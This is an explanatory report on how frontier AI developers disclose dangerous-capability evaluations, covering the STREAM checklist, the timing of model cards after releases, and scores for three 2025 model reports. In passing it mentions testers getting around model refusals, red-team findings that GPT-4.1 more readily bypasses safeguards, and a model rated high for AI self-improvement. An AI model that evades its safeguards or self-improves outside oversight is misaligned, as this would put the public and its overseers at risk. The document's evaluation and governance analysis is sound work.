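# How far frontier AI developers meet proposed standards for reporting evaluations, 2024 to 2026

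## What developers publish and what the proposed standards ask for

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of them run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a new model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Most of the companies publish an account of these tests, usually around the time they release the model. Outsiders depend on that account because few of them could run the tests themselves. Since 2024, several groups have proposed standards for what the account should contain, and others have scored published accounts for completeness. The quality of a company's reporting is separate from the quality of its tests and the safety of its model.

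### The documents

Developers most often publish a document called a model card or system card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard description to accompany a machine-learning model. The frontier companies' versions often look more like scientific preprints or technical reports. The companies use the names loosely, so this section calls all of these documents "model reports", as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) do in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* A company's own staff write the model report, often under heavy time pressure before a launch, and sometimes draw on tests by outside evaluators.

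A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets a critical threshold at a model whose step-by-step instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A framework applies to successive models, so readers look in a particular model's report to find out whether that model has reached the threshold, and on what evidence.

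Companies also write risk reports, which use evidence to argue how large the risk from their models is. A risk report may cover several models at once, or models that the company uses only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, proposes a common format for reports on internal models, in which a company describes its safeguards and the risk that remains. The guide's main audience is company safety teams, followed by regulators and auditors.

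OpenAI has said it will publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for deploying a model. Anthropic has promised "key information" about evaluation and deployment, except for sensitive details. Neither promise specifies how much the company will disclose about any one test.

A test score is hard to interpret without details of how the test was run and how well people do on it. In a hypothetical case, a company reports that its new model scored 62% on a test of virology troubleshooting, and concludes that the model poses little biological risk. The company then adds that the model took the test once and got 31 of 50 multiple-choice questions right. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 75%, so a small gap between this model and another means little. The company also reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 55%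 on the same questions. The model now looks roughly as good as an expert, which casts doubt on the claim of little risk. Finally, the company discloses that it tested the model with its safety training in place, and that the model refused ten questions, which the graders marked as wrong. The model got about 78% of the 40 questions it attempted right. Someone who found a way around the refusals might get help of that quality, or somewhat worse if the refused questions were the hard ones.

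### Who wrote STREAM, and what it covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), tries to list the details that make such a score interpretable. Version 1, from August 2025, has 28 criteria and covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on the misuse of chemical and biological ("ChemBio") agents. It starts there because the misuse of these agents is well studied and there seems to be more agreement on capability thresholds for them than for many other risks.

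There are eight authors. Tom Reed and Luca Righetti work at GovAI, a research group on AI governance. Jide Alaga and Chris Painter work at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Rishi Bommasani is at Stanford, and Tegan McCaslin is independent. SecureBio makes the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that several companies use in their model reports, so some of the authors know the work first-hand and have a stake in how companies present it.

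The draft grew out of a checklist that Righetti wrote in 2024. The three lead authors each extended it separately, then merged their versions. They asked for comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and the frontier companies, chosen for their experience with transparency standards, ChemBio test design or misuse research. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two recent model reports, and the authors reworded criteria in response to their feedback.

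The acknowledgements list names without affiliations, so a reader cannot tell which companies took part or how many of the 23 they supplied. McCaslin and colleagues say they adapted or removed criteria that experts flagged as potentially sensitive, and adjusted the standard after hearing from companies and outside evaluators about the workload. These changes make it harder for a company to dismiss the list as impractical, but they also mean the list may omit information that outsiders want and companies would rather not publish.

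Graders count only what appears in the model report, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. A company that leaves out a human comparison gets no credit, even if the benchmark's designers published one in their own paper. Graders also do not assess the quality of the test. A company could meet every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as it disclosed enough for an outsider to see the flaw, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

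### Minimum, full credit and attestation

Each criterion has a "minimum" level, which covers a short list of essentials, and a "full credit" level, which requires more detail. To meet the minimum for test size, for example, a company must report how many questions it gave the model. If it used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how the company chose the subset, since a selection of unusually hard questions could make a capable model look weak.

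A company gets half a point (partially satisfied) for supplying the whole minimum, and a full point (satisfied) for also supplying all or most of the rest. Extra detail generally cannot make up for a missing piece of the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a model report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. They included the half point to recognise good-faith efforts that fall short.

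The 28 criteria never all apply to the same test. Some apply only to tests graded by people, others only to tests graded by software, and neither set applies to multiple-choice tests. Different criteria also apply depending on whether a test includes a human comparison. Usually 19 to 23 criteria apply to a single test, so a count of satisfied criteria means little without the number that applied.

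Some details would be dangerous to publish, such as questions that reveal how to make a pathogen more harmful. A company can redact these details or use an attestation. For an attestation, the company gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, discloses this in the model report, and includes a statement from that body. Graders then treat the details as reported, so companies cannot use the danger of publishing as an excuse for saying nothing. But readers still cannot check the details and have to trust the judgement and independence of the body that saw them.

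### The six categories

Threat relevance comes first and has three criteria. The company should say which capability the test measures and which threat it bears on, including the sort of attacker, the sort of weapon, and the help from the model that would make the difference. A test of laboratory troubleshooting might bear on a small group of novices who lack hands-on skill, and hardly at all on a state weapons programme. The company should also say what score would be strong evidence that the model has the capability ("rule in") or lacks it ("rule out"). For full credit, it must say whether it chose that score before or after running the test, since a company that chooses afterwards can pick a threshold to suit the result. If a test played no real part in the safety assessment, saying so is enough. Lastly, because a real question often conveys a test's difficulty better than a description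 does, the company should print a sample question and answer, redacted if need be, and state whether the sample is typical.

Nine criteria cover test construction and grading, more than any other category. Readers need the number of questions and the answer format, because multiple-choice questions limit the possible answers and sometimes contain clues to the right one. They also need to know about any departure from the designers' recommended method. For example, OpenAI converted a multiple-choice benchmark called ProtocolQA to an open-ended one for its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who missed it would compare the score with results from the multiple-choice version. Developers should also explain who wrote the answer key and how it was checked, because keys contain mistakes, and an over-strict key can lead graders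 to reject a correct answer that uses different units.

If people graded open-ended answers, the company should report how many graders it used, their qualifications, how it recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how they settled disagreements. For full credit, it should also report a measure of agreement between graders, such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If another AI model did the grading, the company should identify it, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. The comparison matters because automated graders can recognise answers from models of their own family and mark them more generously.

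Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through the choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts and any extra training for the test. STREAM has three criteria for elicitation, which are important because a low score may reflect either a weak model or poor elicitation. The company should identify the model version it tested and say how that version differs from the released one. It should say which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them. It should also list its elicitation methods, including any scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and work in steps). Full credit requires specifics, such as limits on computing time, sampling settings and, if possible, sample prompts.

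McCaslin and colleagues cite Davidson and others (2023), who found that single techniques of this kind could raise a model's benchmark results to the level of much larger models. Safeguards do not always lower scores. In two ChemBio tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals also damaged the model's abilities. Developers therefore have a reason to test both versions and report both results.

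For model performance, the company should report suitable summary figures, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The average describes typical behaviour, but the maximum also matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. Under the remaining criterion, the company should report results under other conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that none were tried. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example in which a model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, more time and the best of five attempts. Publishing only the first number would be accurate but would give readers a poor idea of what a determined user could get from the model.

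A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. For ChemBio tests, the most useful one is usually a human baseline, the score of people on the same test. "Expert" can mean almost anything, so the company should give the participants' number, fields and qualifications. It should also report their scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it should explain how it recruited and motivated the participants and report the uncertainty in their scores. Careless reporting can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is. For example, bored or rushed experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous.

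If there is no human baseline, the company should explain why and offer another reference point. Many companies compare a new model with their previous ones. McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on this comparison can lead to what they call ratcheting, where each model looks only slightly better than the last while the absolute level rises past the point of concern without anyone remarking on it.

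The five criteria on interpretation apply once to the whole set of ChemBio tests. The company should state its conclusion about the model's capabilities and risk, and what it did as a result. For full credit, it should say how much each test contributed to that conclusion and mention other evidence, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to probe the model. It should name the results that would have changed its conclusion, and say whether it registered them in advance with a credible outside party. Otherwise, a company can keep finding reasons why the latest result falls short of the threshold.

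The developer should also predict how performance may improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use the model. If it releases the model's weights (the numerical parameters that let others run and modify the model), which is hard to undo, the prediction should cover 12 to 24 months. The developer should disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before deployment and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them.

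McCaslin and colleagues expect that many of the criteria need only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. They are plainly right about criteria such as the number of questions or the answer format. The interpretation criteria also take few words, but a company that reports that three members of the safety team dissented, or that they had two days to read the results, gives critics something to quote. That alone is a reason to expect reporting on these criteria to lag behind reporting on the technical ones.

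Any checklist offers limited protection against bad faith. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's handling of its painkiller Vioxx as warnings about industries that report on their own products. STREAM would do more about obscured or omitted results, as in Merck's case, than about rigged tests, as in Volkswagen's. Advance registration and outside attestation help somewhat, but a reader of a complete report still takes the company's word for most of it.

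### Tests outside version 1

The restriction to benchmarks leaves out some of the strongest evidence, such as human uplift studies. In these studies, researchers give one group access to a model and another only ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare how well each group performs a task. McCaslin and colleagues regard uplift studies as increasingly important, partly because models are nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks. Their appendix offers preliminary advice on reporting these studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. They also point to established rules in medicine such as CONSORT, the guideline for reporting clinical trials. They do not consider version 1 sufficient for uplift studies or red-teaming.

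They also wrote that extending STREAM to cyberattacks or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward. When Reed and colleagues applied the standard in October 2025, version 1 was still the latest. Other groups have since written guidance on related topics, but none of it extends STREAM. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers the experimental design behind uplift studies, but avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word assumes an improvement that the data may not show. In February, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described draft best practices for automated benchmark tests. A document for third-party evaluators by the international network NAAIMES (2026) distinguishes several types of evaluation, including uplift studies, and refers readers elsewhere for the added difficulties of testing agents, which are models that carry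 out tasks in many steps.

### Other proposals

The field took its reporting format from the 2019 model card, which is now dated. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, point out that it has no dedicated structure for safety tests and does not require developers to link each claimed capability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, instead drew on the periodic transparency reports of social media platforms. In the same period, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, used interviews and workshops with its members' own experts to collect early best practices for designing, running and disclosing safety tests in its *Issue Brief*.

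*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers who the evaluators were, who paid them, how the company chose them, and what access they had. STREAM covers some of this, but a report could score well on it without making clear whether the outside evaluator was independent. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is mainly about how to test general-purpose AI (GPAI), with documentation as the final stage. Dhar and colleagues' own EvalCards are short summaries for a wide readership, with a procedure for challenging a developer's claims.

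The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate proposal and is more sceptical of checklists. It argues that forms which evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work and have seldom caught on. Its system automatically gathers published results and benchmark descriptions and flags what is missing, which has let the researchers audit public reporting on a large scale. However, the software can only collect what someone has published. The proposal deliberately leaves decisions made during testing to other mechanisms, such as registration in advance, whereas STREAM asks companies to describe some of those decisions in the model report.

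| Proposal | What it describes | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model cards, 2019 | One model | Basic details, performance, ethical considerations |
| *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* | A developer's models, at regular intervals | Results and methods of internal and outside evaluations, among other facts about the models |
| Audit Cards, from Staufer and colleagues | One audit | Evaluators, scope, method, access, integrity and review, with justifications, assumptions and limitations |
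| Suggestions from RAND | The conduct of an evaluation | Design, implementation, execution and documentation, for benchmarks and uplift studies |
| STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues | ChemBio benchmarks in one model report | 28 criteria, from the threat to the company's conclusion |
| EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues | One model's evaluations | Languages and media tested, benchmarks, prompts, safety results, outside risk assessments |
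| Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues | Published results across many models | Reproducibility, completeness, origin and comparability of scores |

### What counts as taking up a standard

Asking whether companies "follow" these standards can confuse three things: publication, uptake and explicit adoption. Publication means that a company released a model report at all, which a list of releases and dates can settle. Uptake, in the sense that matters most to a reader, means that the report contains the recommended details, whether or not the company has ever mentioned a standard. This is harder to establish, because someone has to read the report against a list and make judgements. Reed and colleagues had two analysts assess most tests independently and still found some subjectivity unavoidable. Explicit adoption is narrower and means that the company itself states that it follows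 a named standard or uses its template.

A company can report details that STREAM asks for (uptake) without saying it follows the standard (adoption). The three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each contained some of these details, although all three appeared before STREAM did. A company could also announce that it follows STREAM and then omit half the details. When reports written after August 2025 include the details, their presence alone does not show that STREAM was the cause, since a company may have had its own reasons or copied a competitor.

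Researchers can also assess content only where companies publish it. Reed and colleagues chose reports with enough ChemBio detail to be worth comparing. Some other companies had released no report for their flagship models, or had written too little about their ChemBio tests to score. The results therefore describe the most open companies and probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its tests.

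## Whether an evaluation report was published, and when

The simplest measure of uptake compares the day people outside the company could first use a model with the day the company first published safety results for it. During any gap, people are using the model while outsiders have little to rely on except the company's assurance that it ran tests. Several companies left gaps of weeks in 2025, and critics judged them against promises the companies had made to governments. For most of the 2026 flagship releases whose dates are known, the gap is a few days or zero. The record is less complete for Meta and xAI, and even less complete for developers outside the United States.

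### What the companies had promised

AI companies first promised to publish evaluation reports in July 2023, as part of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration announced. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to describe the companies' safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". They were also to cover significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

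A model is "within scope" only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the document names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. It leaves open whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each new release. Nearly every flagship since July 2023 is covered if it means the former, but if it means the latter, a company has committed to a report only when it releases the most powerful model in the world. The document also sets no deadline for publishing a report.

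The second promise came from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also agreed to "provide public transparency" on how they assess and manage risk, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Finally, they agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

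The Seoul commitments are slightly wider in scope than the stricter reading of the White House text, since they include models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They set a deadline for safety frameworks, which were due by the next summit, in France, but not for reports on individual models.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, advertising it as its most capable model and ahead of competitors on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card a week later. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether Google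 had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, called the lapses at Google and other companies "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made the commitments voluntarily.

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April, 22 days after the experimental version of 25 March. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a governance expert who called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome".

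Google explained that it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). In the April card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". That sentence no longer appears in the introduction to the version that Google updated on 9 May.

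Google may have dropped the sentence because it was moving those results into the card. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, recorded a 17-page version of the card in its July 2025 comparison of developers, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Eight of those pages covered frontier risk evaluations, and the card still described the technical report as forthcoming. The report was out by 27 June, when *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), Google's updated card for the general release, referred readers to it. That was 94 days after the experimental version was released.

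The wording of the promises only partly supports Google's defence. The White House commitments cover "public releases" and make no exception for experimental or preview versions, and the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March. Google had also advertised the model as the leader, so it could hardly argue that the model fell short of the frontier. The lack of a deadline does help Google, since a report published three weeks after release can still meet the promises. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* concedes that the company may not technically have broken its word, but objects that for weeks nobody outside knew whether Google had tested the model or whether it had dangerous capabilities. Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model, but it gave no results, so outsiders still could not tell whether the model had dangerous capabilities.

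The dispute resumed in August, when 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their work. The first two requests would have closed the gaps that Google had relied on. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. About five months after the public first got access to Gemini 2.5, it also confirmed that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model.

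### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it did not plan to write one. A spokesperson justified this by saying that GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI later added that the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model", according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The company also pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

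Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged in the same TechCrunch article that system cards were voluntary and that each company could decide when to publish one. But before the 2023 AI summit in Britain, OpenAI had told governments that system cards were "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk.

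OpenAI's textual argument is the stronger one if the frontier moves with each release, but it fails if the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, because OpenAI itself presented GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Woodside's point holds regardless of how the promises are worded. A model can be weaker than the best one available and still be cheaper, faster and better at coding than the models people were using before, all of which someone planning misuse would value. The problem with a non-frontier exemption is that the company decides what counts as the frontier, and outsiders see no test results with which to challenge that decision.

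Outsiders tried to supply some evidence. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI had a commercial interest in such findings, and its tests covered safeguards rather than how much harm the model could help cause.

OpenAI had published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 by the time it brought the model to ChatGPT users in May, about a month after release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* lists 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and 0.96 on a set of such attempts written by people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page OpenAI also opened to publish continuing results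 on hallucination, harmful content and how easily safeguards can be bypassed. Tests of this kind do not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The complaint about GPT-4.1 was the second of its kind against OpenAI in a few months. Earlier in 2025, the company had launched Deep Research, a model that carries out long research tasks, weeks before publishing the model's system card.

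### Llama 4 and Grok 4

Critics often put Meta's Llama 4 on the same list, but Meta had published a card by 9 April 2025, within days of the model's release. That day, Nolan and Kahn reported the complaint that the card was short and lacked detail. Neither their article nor Nolan's in August quotes a reply from Meta. Llama 4's card came out sooner after release than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Nolan judged the two about equally brief.

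It is unclear when xAI first published the model card for Grok 4. xAI released the model in July 2025, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025". If that was the first version, the card came out several weeks after the model. There may have been an earlier version, however, so the card was first published on 20 August at the latest.

xAI has continued to publish cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), of 7 April 2026, describes tests for malicious use and loss of control, along with the model's capabilities in weapons-related science, cyberattacks and manipulation. This sits awkwardly with Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, who call Grok 4.6, a later model, the first Grok with any extensive model card. They may simply set a higher bar for "extensive", but the two earlier cards do exist.

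### Releases since late 2025

By late 2025, same-day reports had become common at Google and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. That month Google also published a separate risk assessment, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). OpenAI published its GPT-5.2 card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, on 11 December, the day it released the model.

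OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 bears directly on the 2025 argument about previews, because it indicates that a company can publish what it has before testing is finished. OpenAI opened the model to a limited group on 26 June 2026, as announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and issued a system card for the preview while saying that it was still testing. A fuller card, *GPT-5.6*, was online by 9 July, as the company moved to general release.

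The early September releases followed a similar pattern. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* online by that day. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and lists the same date for the card. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and by 10 September Campsie and colleagues could link to a book-length commentary on the models' documentation.

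The publication delay for Gemini 4 Argon depends on which date counts as its release. Google announced the model on 30 September with restricted access. Its list dates the card 13 October, the same day as a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also dates from October. The delay could be as long as 13 days if counted from the announcement, but there may be none if counted from wider access. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally of releases in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, puts the launch after 7 October, which suggests that its compilers used the date of wider access.

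The same problem arises with Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), is dated 28 October, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the release date as 10 November. A copy of Google's list whose newest entry is dated 5 November has no card for Carbon. The card would have been at least eight days late if the model was released on 28 October, but the copy shows no delay if it was released on 10 November. Google released two other models, Hydrogen and Neon, after 5 November, so the copy doesn't show whether they had cards.

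OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz had discussed their system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by 21 November.

The evidence on Meta is weaker. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* analyses a Safety & Preparedness Report for the first model in the Muse Spark line, which succeeded Llama. Muse Spark 1.3, from early September, appears in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection comparing what companies disclose. Its inclusion suggests that Meta published some documentation, but does not show when any safety report was published.

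| Model | Release | First known report with safety results | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | Early 2025 | System card, weeks later | Weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as experimental | Six-page card, 16 April; technical report by 27 June | 22 days to the card; up to 94 to the technical report |
| Llama 4 | Early April 2025 | Card, by 9 April | Days at most |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some safety scores in May | About a month to the scores |
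| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card, by 20 August | Unclear; possibly several weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card, 18 November | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | System card, 11 December | None |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026, as a limited preview | System card for the preview | None apparent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Documentation, by 10 September | Nine days at most |
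| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Card, by 2 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Safety overview, by 3 September | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, restricted; wider access in October | Card, by 13 October | 13 days at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | System card, by 21 November | Four days at most |

The table is a small sample. Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November 2026 alone. The table omits Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 4, among others, which does not mean their developers published nothing. The 2025 rows are there largely because journalists wrote about late reports, and journalists rarely cover punctual ones. This selection exaggerates the contrast between the two years. OpenAI and Google seem to have become prompter in reporting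 on their flagship models, but the table cannot support a claim about the whole industry.

### The limits of dates

Some models need more than one release date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, recommends recording separate dates for a model's announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and its actual use by different groups. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access to it on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. A safety report published between those dates would have come after people could use the model but before Moonshot released the weights, a step it could not undo.

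A report published on time may also contain very little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, for known limitations and acceptable use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card describes its safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. Referring to earlier cards is reasonable when little has changed, but readers must trust the company's judgement on that. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute listed one developer's 22-page technical report that had no content on safety evaluations. A table that counted any technical document as an evaluation report would have credited that developer with publishing one.

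Publication dates don't show whether a report's results came from the model that was deployed. In December 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version than the one it had deployed, according to TechCrunch. Judging companies by dates also favors one that publishes six pages with little detail on launch day over one that takes another week to explain how it ran its tests.

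The largest omission is use inside the company. The table measures delay from when outsiders get access, but a developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time by then. A system card published on launch day would count as on time however long that internal use had lasted. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally, with controls similar to those for outside use. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model at that level that it had released to outsiders. The risk of AI self-improvement arises mainly when a developer uses a model for its own research, and companies do not have to announce when such use begins.

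## Three model reports scored against the STREAM checklist

A report published on launch day can still omit most of what a reader needs to interpret the results. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues graded the ChemBio benchmark disclosures in three model reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best-documented test in any of them met just over half of the criteria that applied to it. Many of the omissions look easy to fix, but some important details appeared in none of the reports.

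### How the grading worked

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of the period. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately. The team then met to discuss the grades and agree on a single set.

A grader has to decide, for instance, whether half a sentence on prompting counts as a brief description of it. If two people grade independently and disagree, either the report or the criterion is probably unclear. The companies could also object to the grades and point out any passages the analysts had overlooked.

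Only one analyst graded the Gemini 2.5 Pro report in the first round, because the team was short of time, but all three authors reviewed it in detail at the meeting. A single reader is more likely to miss a detail than to imagine one, so any resulting error probably lowered Gemini's score. Such an error is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the best-documented Gemini test would have had to meet five or six more criteria to match the best o3 test's share of applicable criteria.

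Five days after publishing the paper, Reed and colleagues issued a revised version with supplementary files that break the criteria into their elements and give the reasons for the grades. Readers who disagree with a grade can therefore challenge the reason given for it.

### The scores

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one of the three reports. Another eight were met only in part, and no report met the remaining seven at all. The table shows the best-documented test in each report, so the other tests in the same report did no better.

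| Model report | Best score for a single test | Share of applicable criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The total is 23 rather than STREAM's 28 because some criteria are alternatives to each other. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) has three criteria for human graders, three for software graders, three for tests with a human baseline and two for tests without one. An open-ended test with one kind of grader and a human baseline is therefore scored on 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria, or 22 without the baseline. A multiple-choice test needs neither kind of grader, so it has 20 criteria with a human baseline and 19 without.

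These totals also indicate which kind of test was best documented in each report. For o3 it was a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, for Opus 4 an open-ended test with a human baseline, and for Gemini a multiple-choice test without one. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests both scored 11, but three more criteria applied to Anthropic's because people or software had to grade the answers.

In their discussion, Reed and colleagues also mislabel the request for an example question as criterion 1.i. In the checklist it is 1.iii, while 1.i concerns the capability and threat that a test addresses. A reader who looked up 1.i would conclude that none of the companies had explained which threat they were testing for. The surrounding text is plainly about example questions, so the error doesn't affect the finding.

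Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so Reed and colleagues see "low hanging fruit" for companies willing to learn from one another. Some improvements would take only a few minutes, such as copying the number of questions or the human scores from a benchmark's original paper. However, even a report that combined the best treatment of every criterion would have fully satisfied only eight of the 23 criteria, all of which McCaslin and colleagues require.

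The totals also give every criterion the same weight. A company gets as much credit for stating how many questions a test had as for explaining what results would have changed its mind about the model's risk. The number of questions takes seconds to report and helps a reader less than the explanation does. Two reports with equal totals could therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

### What a missing detail can hide

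Reed and colleagues use the Virology Capabilities Test to show why the format of a test matters. In the single-answer version, the model picks one option. In the harder version, which the test's maker, SecureBio, calls multiple-response, the model has to select every correct option. OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 both score 59% on the single-answer version, but on the multiple-response version o3 scores 44% and o1 scores 35%.

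A reader who saw only the single-answer scores would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, while one who saw only the scores on the harder version would conclude that it was clearly better. Comparisons between companies are even more likely to mislead. If two companies published scores of 59% and 44% without naming the version, the second company's model would look much weaker, although both scores could describe the same model.

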